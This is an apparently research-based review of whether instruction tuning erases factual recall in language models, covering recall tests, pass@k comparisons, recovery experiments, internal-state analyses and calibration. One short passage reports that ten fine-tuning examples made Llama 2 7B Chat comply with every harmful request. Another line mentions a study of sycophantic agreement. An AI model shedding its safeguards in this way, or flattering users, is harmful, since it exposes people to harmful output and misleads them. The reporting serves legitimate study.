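Developers' own reports often don't allow a fair comparison. OpenAI reported GPT-4's 86.4% on MMLU for the base model only, and its main exam results for the RLHF version only. It did compare both versions on 28 multiple-choice exams, but left out free-response questions because its way of collecting answers probably favoured a model that follows instructions. Developers who test both versions sometimes find losses. DeepSeek reported in 2024 that its instruction-tuned models did worse at sentence completion, even at 67 billion parameters. But on MMLU, accuracy rose after tuning in all six pairs of base and tuned models in a 2026 study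 of model confidence.

Some base models, including Olmo 3's, have already been trained on instruction data, a final problem that would remain even with identical prompts. OpenAI also mixed problems from two maths benchmarks into GPT-4's pretraining. If such data makes a model better at taking tests or makes some facts harder to recall, the base model's score already includes some of that change, and later tuning will seem to have a smaller effect. To measure the full effect, you would need a checkpoint from before the developers added any instruction data, and a prompt that works equally well for that checkpoint and the tuned model.

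## Do base models recall more facts than their tuned versions?

Base models clearly recall more facts on some questions. Khalil and Mourad asked four base models and their tuned versions for the areas of lakes, countries and other places, and every base model got more right than its tuned version. The gap was about 30 points for the two Gemma 3 models. Khalil and Mourad concluded that the tuned models had forgotten facts, but their results show only that tuning changed which answers the models are most likely to give. A tuned model that gives a wrong answer may still retain the right one.

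### A test on 100 areas

They ran this test while preparing for the contest described earlier. The workshop that organised it, AKBC (2026), defined the six relations strictly. For example, a venue's capacity means the highest figure ever published, so a model that correctly recalls a stadium's current capacity gets no credit if the stadium used to hold many more people.

The contest score only partly measures recall, because it also rewards correctly giving no answer. About 40% of the people in the city-of-death questions were still alive, so a system that never gave an answer would have scored about 0.40 on those questions, compared with 0.570 for Khalil and Mourad's finished system.

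Areas are a cleaner test because every place has one. The voted score is the share of the 100 places for which a model's most frequent answer was right. The ceiling is the share for which at least one of the 8 to 12 samples was right, so no method of choosing among the samples could score higher.

| Model | Base: voted | Tuned, chat: voted | Tuned, completion prompt: voted | Ceiling, base to tuned |
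| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 27B | 88% | 59% | 58% | 95% to 69% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 72% | 37% | 32% | 84% to 47% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 72% | 64% | 64% | 82% to 77% |
| Mistral-Nemo | 71% | 63% | 66% | 90% to 87% |

The chat format isn't to blame for the gap. Both tuned Gemma 3 models did worse with the completion prompt than in chat.

With only 100 places, the 8-point gaps in the last two rows could easily be due to chance. If you treat the base and tuned scores as independent samples, the standard error of the difference is 6 to 7 points. The Gemma 3 gaps are four to five times the standard error.

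The paper's caption presents the tuned models' ceilings as chat results, but its discussion treats them as results for the completion prompt. This probably matters little for Gemma 3 27B, whose voted score was almost the same either way.

### How much of the loss comes from the weights

The paper's main comparison is between two complete contest systems built on Gemma 3 27B, which differed in much more than the model's weights. Across all six relations, the system with the base model scored 0.684 and the one with the tuned model scored 0.568, a difference of 0.116.

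The base model ran in the completion system described earlier. The tuned model answered through its chat interface, with six solved examples and a different hint for each sample, such as to name a country's neighbours clockwise around its borders. It then judged each candidate answer yes or no, and a small statistical model combined these judgements with how often each answer had come up.

To isolate the effect of the weights, Khalil and Mourad ran the tuned models in the completion system and changed nothing else except to refit the thresholds. The loss was 0.085 for both Gemma 3 models, 0.016 for Mistral-Nemo and 0.000 for Gemma 2 27B. So for Gemma 3 27B, the weights account for roughly three quarters of the headline difference, and the remaining 0.031 comes from the prompt and the rest of the system.

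These figures also imply that the tuned Gemma 3 27B scored about 0.60 in the completion system. That is higher than its 0.568 in the chat system, which Khalil and Mourad present as the best they had for tuned models. The 0.085 figure is therefore the better measure of what tuning did to the model.

A system built around a base model doesn't seem to put every tuned model at a disadvantage. Among the other pairs, the tuned versions of Gemma 2 and Mistral-Nemo lost little or nothing in it. Mistral-Small, a tuned model tested without a base version, scored 0.615 with the completion system and 0.613 with the chat system.

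The headline difference is also very uneven across relations:

| Relation | Questions | Tuned, chat system | Base, completion system | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Area | 100 | 0.617 | 0.820 | 0.203 |
| Venue capacity | 100 | 0.160 | 0.316 | 0.156 |
| City of death | 100 | 0.480 | 0.570 | 0.090 |
| Stock exchanges | 100 | 0.784 | 0.872 | 0.088 |
| Award winners | 10 | 0.271 | 0.338 | 0.067 |
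| Land borders | 67 | 0.946 | 0.958 | 0.012 |

Areas and capacities, weighted by the number of questions, account for about two thirds of the total difference. Khalil and Mourad don't break down the 0.085 this way, so it isn't clear how much of the loss on cities or stock exchanges comes from the weights.

### What a lower ceiling can and cannot show

When the ceiling for Gemma 3 27B fell from 95% to 69%, Khalil and Mourad took this as a sign that the tuned model "forgot facts it learned". But a ceiling over about ten samples depends on how varied the answers are as well as on what the model knows. If a model gives the right answer with probability p on each attempt, it gives it at least once in n attempts with probability

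1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Suppose a base model, asked for a lake's area, gives one particular wrong number 40% of the time, the right number 20% of the time and eight other numbers 5% of the time each. It has an 89% chance of giving the right number at least once in ten attempts. Now suppose tuning makes the model favour its most likely answers more strongly. We can imitate this by raising each probability to the fourth power and rescaling them to add up to 1. The order of the answers doesn't change, but the right number's probability falls to 5.9%, and the chance of getting it at least once in ten attempts roughly halves, to 45%. In a hundred attempts, the tuned model would still have a 99.8% chance of giving the right number at least once.

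Luck can also raise the ceiling of a model that spreads its guesses widely. Suppose a model can only narrow a lake's area to between 100 and 1,000 square kilometres, and guesses evenly on a logarithmic scale within that range. Each guess has about a 4% chance of landing within 5% of the truth, unless the true area is near the edge of the range, and ten guesses have about a 36% chance of including at least one that close. A base model whose answers vary more than its tuned version's would get more of these lucky hits.

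Independent evidence indicates that tuning changes the spread of a model's answers. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) found that the share of samples giving a base model's most common answer roughly matches how often that answer is right. It also found that instruction tuning with reinforcement learning breaks this match.

But narrowing alone doesn't explain the results well, because it shouldn't change the voted answer. In the example above, the same number is the favourite before and after. Gemma 3 27B's voted score fell by 30 points on the same completion prompt, so a wrong number must have replaced the right one as the favourite for at least 30 of the 100 places.

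Narrowing could cause this when a model writes a number digit by digit. For example, a model might give the right area, 536, 40% of the time, and 620 and 690 30% of the time each. Although 536 is the most common answer, 60% of the answers start with a 6, so if the model always picks the most probable next digit, it will start with 6 and get the area wrong.

This probably isn't the main cause, because Khalil and Mourad also varied the temperature, which controls how random the sampling is. The complete system's score stayed about the same between 0.3 and 1.3 once they had refitted the thresholds. Moving across most of that range changes the variety of answers considerably, so making the answers somewhat less varied doesn't seem to lower the score much by itself.

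Tuning most likely changed which numbers the Gemma 3 models give most often and made their other answers rarer. We can't tell from ten samples whether the right area became the second most likely answer or no more likely than a random guess. Khalil and Mourad distinguish between models like Gemma 3, where the right answers disappear from the samples, and models like Mistral-Nemo, where they still appear but lose the vote. With so few samples, this could be the same effect, only stronger in models like Gemma 3.

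### Maths problems and online shopping

Researchers call the ceiling pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Munjal, Christophe and colleagues (2026), in *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?*, compared base and tuned models at pass@20 on the GSM8K maths problems. Without solved examples in the prompt, the large base models scored much higher than the tuned ones. With eight examples, most of the gap disappeared.

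| Model | No examples: base | Tuned | Eight examples: base | Tuned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 70B | 90.8% | 58.2% | 95.4% | 91.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 96.6% | 69.9% | 97.1% | 95.8% |
| Kimi K2 | 98.9% | 67.6% | 97.9% | 95.8% |

Eight examples in the prompt raised tuned Llama 3 70B's score to 91.5% without any change to its weights, so its lower score without them doesn't mean it had forgotten how to do a third of these problems. Prompting and sampling can therefore account for almost all of a drop of more than 30 points in a pass@k score.

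Munjal and colleagues sampled the base and tuned models very differently. For the base models, they started each of the 20 attempts with a different one of the 20 most probable first tokens, which forced the attempts to differ. They sampled the tuned models at a temperature of 0.05, so many of their 20 attempts were probably near-copies. They also required the tuned models to put their reasoning and answer into a fixed data format, while another model extracted the answers from the base models' free text. They acknowledge leaving identical sampling for future work.

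Khalil and Mourad's comparison is much better matched. Their completion system gave the tuned models the same solved examples as the base models, and Gemma 3 still lost 0.085.

*Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (Oh, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence of narrowing. It tested 14 pairs of base and tuned models on tasks that require using tools over several steps, with up to 128 attempts per task. The base models received a simple prompt and a more forgiving way of calling tools. Giving the tuned models the same setup lowered their average scores. The tuned models usually did better on a single attempt, but the base models usually overtook them when given enough attempts. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, the base version of Gemma 4 31B completed more than 85% of tasks at least once in 128 attempts, compared with 56% for the tuned version.

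The tuned model had become more consistent in both its successes and its failures. The share of shopping tasks it completed on every attempt rose from 0% to 26%, while the share it never completed rose from 12.4% to 44%. Raising the temperature increased the number of tasks that models solved at least once but lowered their success rate on a single attempt, which suggests that some of the missing solutions had become rare rather than disappeared.

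On these tasks, the tuned model could reach fewer solutions but was more likely to succeed on its first attempt. Gemma 3 did not gain this benefit on areas, where both its voted score and its ceiling fell. This is another reason to think that tuning did more to its factual recall than sharpen existing preferences.

### How to tell a rare answer from a lost one

An experiment to separate these readings would give both models the same places and the same completion prompt, and draw thousands of answers per place at several temperatures. It would then compare the models' ceilings at settings where their answers are equally varied, for instance where ten samples contain the same average number of different answers. If the tuned model's ceiling rises to match the base model's, tuning only made the right areas rarer, but if it stays far lower, tuning did more than narrow the output.

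Drawing thousands of answers would also produce many hits by chance, so the experiment needs a control. For each lake, you could pick a decoy, such as the area of another lake of roughly the same size, and count how often the samples fall within 5% of it. If a tuned model's samples fall near the true area much more often than near the decoy, the model still has some information about that lake, even if its most common answer is wrong.

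A negative result would be harder to interpret. If the true area came up no more often than the decoy, the tuned model couldn't produce the fact from that prompt, but it might still do so from a different one.

Khalil and Mourad also don't report how many of the tuned model's wrong areas were plausible but wrong numbers, how many were in the wrong unit and how many samples contained no usable number. Refusals probably don't explain the wrong areas. *KoSimpleQA* (2025) reports that on SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, Gemma 3 27B declined to answer only 0.3% of questions, while Llama 3.1 70B declined 65.3%. In a test like Khalil and Mourad's, refusals from a model as cautious as Llama could easily look like lost recall.

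### Why the same model can gain on multiple-choice tests

Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) report in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* that tuning raised Gemma 3 27B's score on the multiple-choice test MMLU by about 1.5 points. They read off the probability each model gave each option, so neither could reason first, and most of the gain remained when both received the same plain prompt. The contrast with areas therefore can't be a side effect of the chat template or of extra reasoning.

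One explanation is that MMLU only tests recognition. Suppose a lake covers 536 square kilometres, and the tuned model, when asked for its area, answers 620 half the time and 536 only 5% of the time. It usually gets the open question wrong. But if the options are 536, 140, 2,300 and 9,000, it could easily pick the right one, because 620 isn't on the list. Adding 620 might well make it fail again. A multiple-choice test can therefore miss a loss of recall because its options leave out the wrong answer that the model is now most likely to give.

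Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing but Not Saying*, tested recall and recognition on the same facts. They fine-tuned the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on medical exam questions, then gave it general trivia questions from TriviaQA. They also wrote multiple-choice versions of a subset of the trivia questions. On that subset, open-question accuracy fell from 63.1% to 43.8% after fine-tuning, while multiple-choice accuracy barely changed. The first token of the right answer also remained near the top of the model's ranking.

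Much of that fall came from the scoring, which required answers to match a reference exactly. On 300 questions that only the base model had got right, 77.3% of the tuned model's answers were too wordy or in the wrong format. With four solved examples in the prompt, the tuned model answered 90% of the 300 correctly. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct showed a similar effect. After the medical training, its exact-match score fell from 30.6% to 1.0%, while its score on a measure that gives partial credit for matching words fell by a smaller proportion, from 39.1% to 13.6%.

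This training covered only medical questions, so it is weak evidence of how much ordinary instruction tuning reduces recall. But it shows that a model can lose a third of its score on open questions while still recognising nearly as many of the answers as before. The scoring problem affects answers about area less, because a program can pick out a number and check whether it falls within the 5% tolerance.

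The two tests also cover different kinds of facts. Many MMLU questions cover textbook material that is explained in many different ways in the training data, and a model can often rule out some of the options by reasoning. A model usually can't work out the area of an obscure lake that way. Khalil and Mourad's results fit this difference, since the tuned model did almost as well as the base model on land borders and far worse on areas and capacities.

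Their results can't show whether the losses come from rarity or from the difficulty of recalling numbers, though. The two relations with the biggest losses are both numerical, and the paper doesn't compare famous places with obscure ones. A loss confined to obscure places would suggest that tuning mainly affects weakly learned facts, while an equal loss on famous places would point to a problem with producing numbers.

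### Trivia questions and differences between models

*From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026), the closest thing to a replication, also points to weakly learned facts. It compared two pairs of models on 1,000 TriviaQA questions, with ten attempts at each, and checked whether the right answer appeared anywhere in the model's reasoning. For Qwen3 14B, the right answer appeared at least once on 86.6% of questions for the copy made from the base model and 85.3% for the developer's tuned version. For Ministral 3 8B, the figures were 83.7% and 80.8%.

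Those differences of 1.3 and 2.9 points are tiny compared with the 26 and 37 points that the Gemma 3 models lost on areas. Answers that the base copies recalled reliably were almost never lost after tuning. Of the 687 answers that the Qwen copy produced in all ten attempts, the developer's tuned version produced all but one at least once. For Ministral, it produced all but three of 582. Most of the change was in answers that came up in only some attempts, and the paper concludes that post-training makes such marginal facts harder to retrieve without erasing knowledge.

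The base model in this comparison had already been fine-tuned on 10,000 examples to reason and state its confidence, which may have reduced its recall or made it better at trivia questions. Both models could also reason before answering, which helps with recall. The result is good evidence that models usually retain common facts through a developer's full post-training, but it doesn't test whether they can still produce a rare number without reasoning first.

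Differences between developers' methods may matter as much as the type of fact. Gemma 2 27B and Gemma 3 27B are the same size and come from the same company, but in the completion system Gemma 2 lost nothing from tuning and Gemma 3 lost 0.085. Gemma 3 12B lost as much as Gemma 3 27B, so size doesn't explain the pattern. Oh and colleagues also found that narrowing varied by family, with the steepest in Gemma 4 and the mildest in Qwen3.5. Something in Google's newer post-training might suppress less likely answers especially strongly, but nobody has tested which part would be responsible.

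Even the stages of a single model's post-training can have different effects. *Stick to What You Know* tested the released checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B and found that preference training increased both the number of supported factual claims and the number of refusals, compared with supervised fine-tuning alone. Reinforcement learning then raised the share of claims that were supported. Those checkpoints were all tuned models, so they don't show how much the base model could recall. A developer who ran Khalil and Mourad's test after each stage could see at which stage the right areas start to disappear.

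## Is a missing fact erased or only harder to reach?

When the tuned Gemma 3 27B gives the wrong area for a lake that its base model got right, post-training may have overwritten the weights that stored the number, or the number may still be there but the model no longer produces it when asked. The wrong answer looks the same either way, so researchers have to change something else and see whether the fact comes back. In several such experiments, most of the missing facts came back. But these experiments mostly involved small models, invented facts or much narrower training than a chatbot gets, and none tested the areas that Gemma 3 no longer gets right.

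### What each explanation predicts

| What the researchers change | If the fact is still stored | If it is gone | How else the right answer could appear |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The prompt | Some wordings bring it back | No wording does | The prompt hints at it |
| The number of samples | It turns up more often than a similar wrong answer | It turns up no more often | Lucky guesses |
| Reasoning before the answer | Related facts may lead the model to it | Reasoning rarely helps | The model works it out from other facts |
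| A little retraining on other facts | It comes back | It stays missing | The training data contains or implies it |
| Internal states, swapped with the base model's | A general change, the same for many facts, can be enough | Only a state that carries the fact helps | The swapped state contains it |

Recovering a missing fact shows that the model still stored it only if the recovery method couldn't have supplied the fact itself. Failing to recover it is weaker evidence that it was erased, because another prompt might have worked. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman and colleagues found that repeated sampling missed some answers that a classifier could identify from the models' internal activity. They had trained the classifier on other questions, so it can't have supplied the answers. The gap between internal scores and outputs averaged 57% for a Gemma model and only 14% for a Llama model, so the same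 sampling test could miss far more in one model than in another.

### Asking in a different form

Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan (2024) gave an early version of the "harder to reach" explanation in *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Models via Implicit Inference*. They proposed that a model infers from its prompt which task to do, and that fine-tuning shifts this inference towards the tasks in the new data. The model can then keep an older ability without using it. They recovered older abilities with unusual prompts, a method called conjugate prompting.

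Later work shows how much can depend on the form of a request. In *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) trained two copies of a small base model, Pythia-410M, on the capitals of fictional countries. They first trained one copy on 1,000 capitals written only as statements, and the other on the same capitals written as statements, questions, dialogue and other forms. They then trained both copies on 1,000 new capitals, using identical statements such as "The capital of X is Y."

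Both copies could complete those statements more than 99% of the time. They were then given the prompt "- Capital of X:", a form that appeared in neither copy's training data. The copy trained only on statements never gave the right capital, while the other did 97.7% of the time. A failure to learn the capitals can't explain this difference, because both copies went through the same second stage and completed the statements equally well.

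The first stage of practice helped even when its answers were wrong. When Jang and colleagues paired every country with the wrong capital in that stage, average accuracy on two unfamiliar forms still rose from 1.2% to 68.1%. The model had apparently learned how to respond to a kind of request, separately from any particular fact.

They also swapped the model's internal state at the last position before the answer. Putting the state from a successful statement into a failing list request raised accuracy from 0% to 96.3%. This isn't conclusive, because a state that close to the answer may already contain it. A further test mostly avoids this problem. They calculated the difference between the states that the two forms of request produce, then added that same direction to every failing request. Accuracy rose to 92.1%. A direction derived from birth years, which can't have contained the capital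 of a fictional country, worked almost as well on capitals (91.0%).

Post-training gives a model a great deal of practice with one form of request, so it could well make some facts easier to reach in a chat. But it's harder to explain Gemma 3's missing areas this way, because the tuned 27B model did about as badly in chat as it did with the completion prompt that worked for its base model.

### Reasoning first

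Calderon and colleagues found that models optimised for reasoning could recover 40–65% of the facts they had encoded but couldn't recall directly if they reasoned before answering, compared with at most 20% of the facts they hadn't encoded. This would fit with reasoning mostly helping a model find what it has stored. Some of the difference could come from inference, though, since a model that never encoded a fact may also lack the related facts needed to work it out.

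Reasoning helped most where direct recall was weakest. It raised Gemini 3 Pro's recall by 20.1 points for facts from rarely visited pages and by 11.3 points for facts from popular ones. The models were also more consistent when they reasoned, so they probably weren't just producing a wider variety of guesses.

In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) studied why this works, using models whose reasoning they could switch on and off. With up to 100 attempts per question, reasoning increased the share of questions that a model got right at least once. In one case this share nearly doubled, although most of the questions needed no chain of deductions.

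Part of the benefit of reasoning came from extra computation. When researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with "Let me think." repeated to the same length, its accuracy on a set of obscure questions rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2%. Much of the rest came from recalling related facts. The researchers took the facts that the model had mentioned while reasoning, removed any that gave away the answer, and put the remainder in the prompt with reasoning switched off. This recovered most of the gain from reasoning. A model asked where Oasis first played might do better after writing down the band's home city and the year it formed. But the model can invent some of these facts, and its final answers were wrong more often when it did.

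None of this shows that post-training made the facts hard to reach, because Calderon and colleagues' list of models includes no base model and *Thinking to Recall* tested none either. The list does include the tuned Gemma 3 27B, so an obvious next step would be to run the same test on its base version.

Some post-training may improve recall. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that, by default, reasoning models don't use reasoning to recall stored facts as well as they could, and that reinforcement learning can train them to do it better. Tan and colleagues' experiment with made-up codes suggests that this kind of training stores almost no arbitrary facts, so the improvement probably comes from better access to facts the model had already stored.

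### Retraining on other facts

In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) introduced the term "spurious forgetting" for a drop in performance that leaves the underlying knowledge in place. They trained a model on the biographies of 100,000 invented people, then taught it to answer questions about them, such as when someone was born. Next they trained it on questions about 20,000 new people. Within 150 training steps, its accuracy on the original questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10%.

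To see whether the old facts were still there, they retrained the model for one pass on half of the old questions and tested it on the other half. It got nearly 100% of the held-out questions right when they retrained it during those first 150 steps, and 96% when they waited until the training on new people had finished. The retraining can't have supplied the held-out answers, because one invented person's birthday can't be inferred from another's.

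Zheng and colleagues report a similar result for safety, but it is much weaker evidence. Ten training examples made Llama 2 7B Chat comply with every harmful request in a test, and ten examples of refusals brought its refusal rate back to about 99%. A general habit of refusing takes very little information to describe, so the refusal examples might have taught it again from scratch, whereas ten examples couldn't have retaught thousands of birthdays.

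In a more recent paper, *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) found that facts can come back without any retraining on old material. They trained a model on two sets of invented biographies, A and B, and then only on new people whose cities, employers and other details came from the same pool as B's. Recall of A collapsed, partly recovered as the model learned the new people, and then began to decline slowly.

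They explain this with a much simpler network. It represents each fact's subject as a list of numbers called a key:

k = √α · μ + √(1 − α) · e,

where μ is the same for every fact, e is specific to one fact, and α sets how much the keys have in common. At the start of the new training, the model often expects answers from A's pool, so its errors all call for the same correction. Because the old keys also contain μ, the correction moves the old facts' internal states too, at a rate of roughly

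dh/dt = −α · δ,

where h is an old fact's internal state and δ is the average error signal from the new facts. The rate is the same for every old fact. The states therefore shift together and keep nearly the same positions relative to one another, but the model now favours answers from the new facts' pool. The information that distinguishes one old fact from another is mostly intact.

The recovery depends on normalisation, a step that rescales each internal state to a fixed size. As the shared shift grows, it leaves less room for the details that distinguish individual facts. This eventually interferes with learning the new facts, so training reverses the shift and many of the old answers return. But smaller changes specific to each fact keep building up and cause the slow decline, which is a lasting loss.

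Palit and colleagues tested this explanation on a real base model, OLMo 2 1B, by tracking facts it had answered correctly before the new training. Its recall of these facts fell, recovered and then slowly declined when they taught it about invented people with randomly chosen employers and cities, but never recovered when they taught it who makes various real products. They think this is because a product gives a clue to its maker, as a car model suggests a carmaker, so the shared shift stays useful and training doesn't reverse it.

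In both cases, removing a single direction from the change to each weight matrix brought back most of the lost facts, while removing a random direction of the same size did nothing. This edit requires knowing the original weights. The spontaneous recovery is better evidence that the facts were still stored, because it happened without using the original weights or the old facts.

A similar objection is more serious for *Spectral Unforgetting* (Abro and Tahir, 2026). Abro and Tahir fine-tuned two models on narrow tasks, then went back to the original weights and added only the strongest patterns in the weight changes from fine-tuning. This repaired about 81% of the damage to benchmark scores on average and kept most of the gains from fine-tuning. The method is useful for repairing a model if you still have the original weights. But those weights contain everything the model knew before, so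 restoring them can't show that the damaged version had kept any of it. Both models had also been instruction-tuned before the experiment.

Ordinary chat training may resemble Palit and colleagues' product experiment more than the one with invented people, because a request nearly always contains clues to the response. If so, more training of the same kind wouldn't necessarily bring hidden facts back, but a different kind might, as preference training sometimes did in *CapTrack*.

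### Comparing the two models' internals

Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, compared base models directly with their tuned versions. They used causal tracing, which looks for the places in a network where information about a fact affects the answer. It takes three runs:

1. Give the model a true statement, "The city of Paris is in France", and save its internal state at every layer and token.
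2. Give it a false one, "The city of Seattle is in France", and do the same.
3. Run the false statement again, but replace one of its states with the matching state from the true statement.

After each statement, the model must output TRUE or FALSE. If replacing a state makes TRUE much more likely, that state carried relevant information. Du and colleagues repeated the third run for every layer and token to map where the information matters, then averaged these maps over many pairs of statements.

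The maps for Llama 3.1 8B and its tuned version were almost identical, with correlations from 0.98 to 0.998 across seven datasets. The most important positions in both were the city, the country and the last token. The correlations probably overstate the match slightly, because Du and colleagues set all values in the lower half of the range to zero before comparing the maps. On a scale from 0 to 1, the largest difference at any single position was between 0.2 and 0.5, depending on the dataset.

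Du and colleagues then swapped states between the two models. States from the base model nearly always worked in the tuned model, but those from the tuned model often failed in the base model. They concluded that post-training keeps the old representations usable and adds new ones.

This shows that the tuned model can still use a fact when the base model's state provides it, but not that it can still produce that state by itself. A tuned model could have lost the area of Vygozero and still answer correctly when given a state in which the base model had already retrieved it. The averaged maps wouldn't reveal the loss either, because they show where the model handles a type of fact, not which individual facts remain.

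Du and colleagues also found that the base and tuned models distinguish true statements from false ones in nearly the same way. For each model, they averaged the internal states over true statements and over false ones, and took the difference between the two averages as the model's "truthfulness direction". A classifier built from the base Llama's direction was about as accurate on the tuned model's states as one built from the tuned model's own direction, with differences of less than 4 points on all six test sets. Adding the base model's direction to the tuned model's states also switched the tuned model's answers between TRUE and FALSE about as effectively as adding its own direction.

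The result for refusals was very different. Adding the tuned Llama's own refusal direction made it refuse every harmless request in the test, but adding the base model's made it refuse only 8%. The method can therefore detect a large change between the two models, which makes the similarity of their truthfulness directions more convincing.

The statements in these tests were short and clearly true or false, and the main models had only 7 or 8 billion parameters. The models also had to judge answers they were given, which tests recognition and provides little evidence about recall.

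Two other studies suggest that post-training mostly changes how strongly existing parts of a network affect its answer. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) found that post-training left the retrieval of answers "essentially untouched" but amplified the parts that carry an opinion stated in the prompt. *Rewired or Gated?* (2026) found that when a prompt contradicted something the model knew, tuned models used largely the same parts as their base models but gave less weight to short false claims. A model can therefore keep a fact and still answer differently after tuning, because tuning has changed how much the prompt affects its answer relative to its own knowledge.

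### Which losses look recoverable?

If the loss were only a general bias in the model's word choice, it would be easy to reverse. Yang (2026), in *Less Loss, Fixed Weights*, tested this on 14 pairs of models, most of them a base model and a further-trained version. Yang gave each token a fixed bonus or penalty, adjusted how spread out the predictions were, and measured how much of the lost ability to predict web text came back.

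The fixed correction recovered at most 36% of the loss in text prediction, in the tuned version of OLMo 2 7B. It recovered 23% in the tuned version of OLMo 2 1B, whose base model Palit and colleagues used, and about 1% in Qwen models with extra maths training. Even a partial recovery is hard to interpret, because the same correction recovered 29% of the loss in a simulated model that Yang had damaged at random. These results make a simple bias unlikely as the main explanation for the loss in text prediction. They are weak evidence about facts, because facts account for only part of what makes web text predictable, and a fact could be hidden in ways that no fixed correction would undo.

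Losses that depend on the form of the request or the answer are the most likely to be recoverable. For example, Llama 3.1 8B seemed to lose trivia answers after medical training, but most came back when it was given a few solved examples. Sudden losses early in new training also look recoverable, at least for facts the model had learned thoroughly. Zheng and colleagues' model could answer nearly all the questions about the invented people before the new training began, but a fact such as an obscure lake's area may appear only a few times in pretraining and so may be learned less thoroughly.

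Gemma 3 lost some rare numbers, but Khalil and Mourad drew too few samples to show whether the right answers had vanished or only become less frequent. The facts that Harmon and colleagues counted as forgotten, question by question, could also be either erased or harder to reach. Some of these facts may be erased, since Palit and colleagues found lasting erosion as well as temporary loss.

Zheng and colleagues' test would suit this case well. You could briefly retrain the tuned Gemma 3 on half of the areas that its base model knew, then ask for the other half. Areas, like birthdays, can't be inferred from one another, so if the retrained model gave many of the missing numbers correctly, they must still have been in the weights. If it gave few, that would be the first good evidence that ordinary instruction tuning had erased them, though a longer or different kind of retraining might still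 recover them.

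## Does instruction tuning damage a model's sense of what it knows?

In most tests it does. Tuned models give wrong answers with much more confidence than base models, even when they get more questions right. Much of the damage seems to be inflated confidence rather than lost information, because fairly simple corrections undo a good deal of it. The damage matters whether or not a fact the tuned model gets wrong is still in its weights, because a wrong figure for a lake's area does less harm if the model also shows that it is unsure.

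### Measuring calibration

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Of the answers it gives with 70% confidence, 70% should be correct. "Confidence" might mean the probability the model assigns to an answer, the share of repeated samples that agree on it, or the number the model writes when asked how confident it is. These can differ a lot for the same answer.

The usual measure is expected calibration error. Testers sort a model's answers into bins by confidence and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct answers. Here is an invented example with 100 answers:

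| Confidence bin | Answers | Average confidence | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50–60% | 20 | 55% | 11 | 55% | 0 points |
| 70–80% | 30 | 75% | 18 | 60% | 15 points |
| 90–100% | 50 | 95% | 40 | 80% | 15 points |

The calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

0.20 × 0 + 0.30 × 15 + 0.50 × 15 = 12 points.

A low calibration error doesn't guarantee that the confidence is useful. This model got 69 answers right, so if it gave 69% confidence to every answer, its calibration error would be zero, but you couldn't tell which answers to check. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) points out this weakness and describes two measures that help. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence and the result (1 for right, 0 for wrong),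 and a model can't minimise it by giving the same figure every time. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so a score of 50% is no better than a coin toss.

Tuning could therefore inflate a model's confidence but still leave the right answers ranked above the wrong ones, or it could disrupt the ranking, which is much harder to repair.

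### Early results from Anthropic and OpenAI

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) tested Anthropic's base models on multiple-choice questions and measured the probability they gave each option's letter. The largest model, with 52 billion parameters, was well calibrated on a wide range of subjects. Including solved examples in the prompt improved calibration, but replacing one of the options with "none of the above" made it much worse.

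A version trained with RLHF looked badly miscalibrated, but Kadavath and colleagues largely fixed this on three tests by raising the temperature to 2.5. This divides the model's scores for the options by 2.5 before they become probabilities, so 95% confidence in one of two options becomes 76%. The model still prefers the same option, and on two-option questions its answers keep the same ranking by confidence. That the correction worked suggests RLHF had mostly inflated the model's confidence. Kadavath and colleagues warned that more intensive training might do damage that a temperature change couldn't repair.

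OpenAI found the same pattern in GPT-4 a year later. On part of MMLU, the base model's confidence generally matched its accuracy. Post-training made the match significantly worse, although it barely changed the model's average exam score. Few developers have published such a comparison since. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the public reports for nine recent models or model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration results.

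### Why predicting text makes a model calibrated

On a multiple-choice test, a model's answer is a single token, and pretraining directly rewards accurate probabilities for single tokens. Base models are also calibrated on open questions, which is more surprising because different strings, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris", can have the same meaning. To measure this, Nakkiran and colleagues sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped them by meaning and took the largest group's share as the model's confidence.

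Their explanation is that a miscalibrated model would be missing an easy way to predict text better. Suppose that whenever 70% of a model's answers agree, the shared answer is right only 60% of the time. The model could multiply the probability of every string with that meaning by about 0.64 and rescale, lowering its confidence to 60%. This would reduce its loss on the correct answers by about 0.03 bits per question. Pretraining rewards such reductions, so if the adjustment is easy to learn, the model should already have learned it.

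Nakkiran and colleagues proved in full one part of this argument, which is that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense if and only if no adjustment of this type, based only on its confidence, would improve its predictions. It is harder to show that a model can learn the adjustment, because it writes one token at a time. To make "Paris" less likely in all its phrasings, the model needs some information, before it writes the first word, about how likely it is to end up answering Paris. They proved that the adjustment takes only a small extra computation if the model has this information throughout its answer. Theory only partly supports the remaining assumption, that pretraining finds all such easy improvements.

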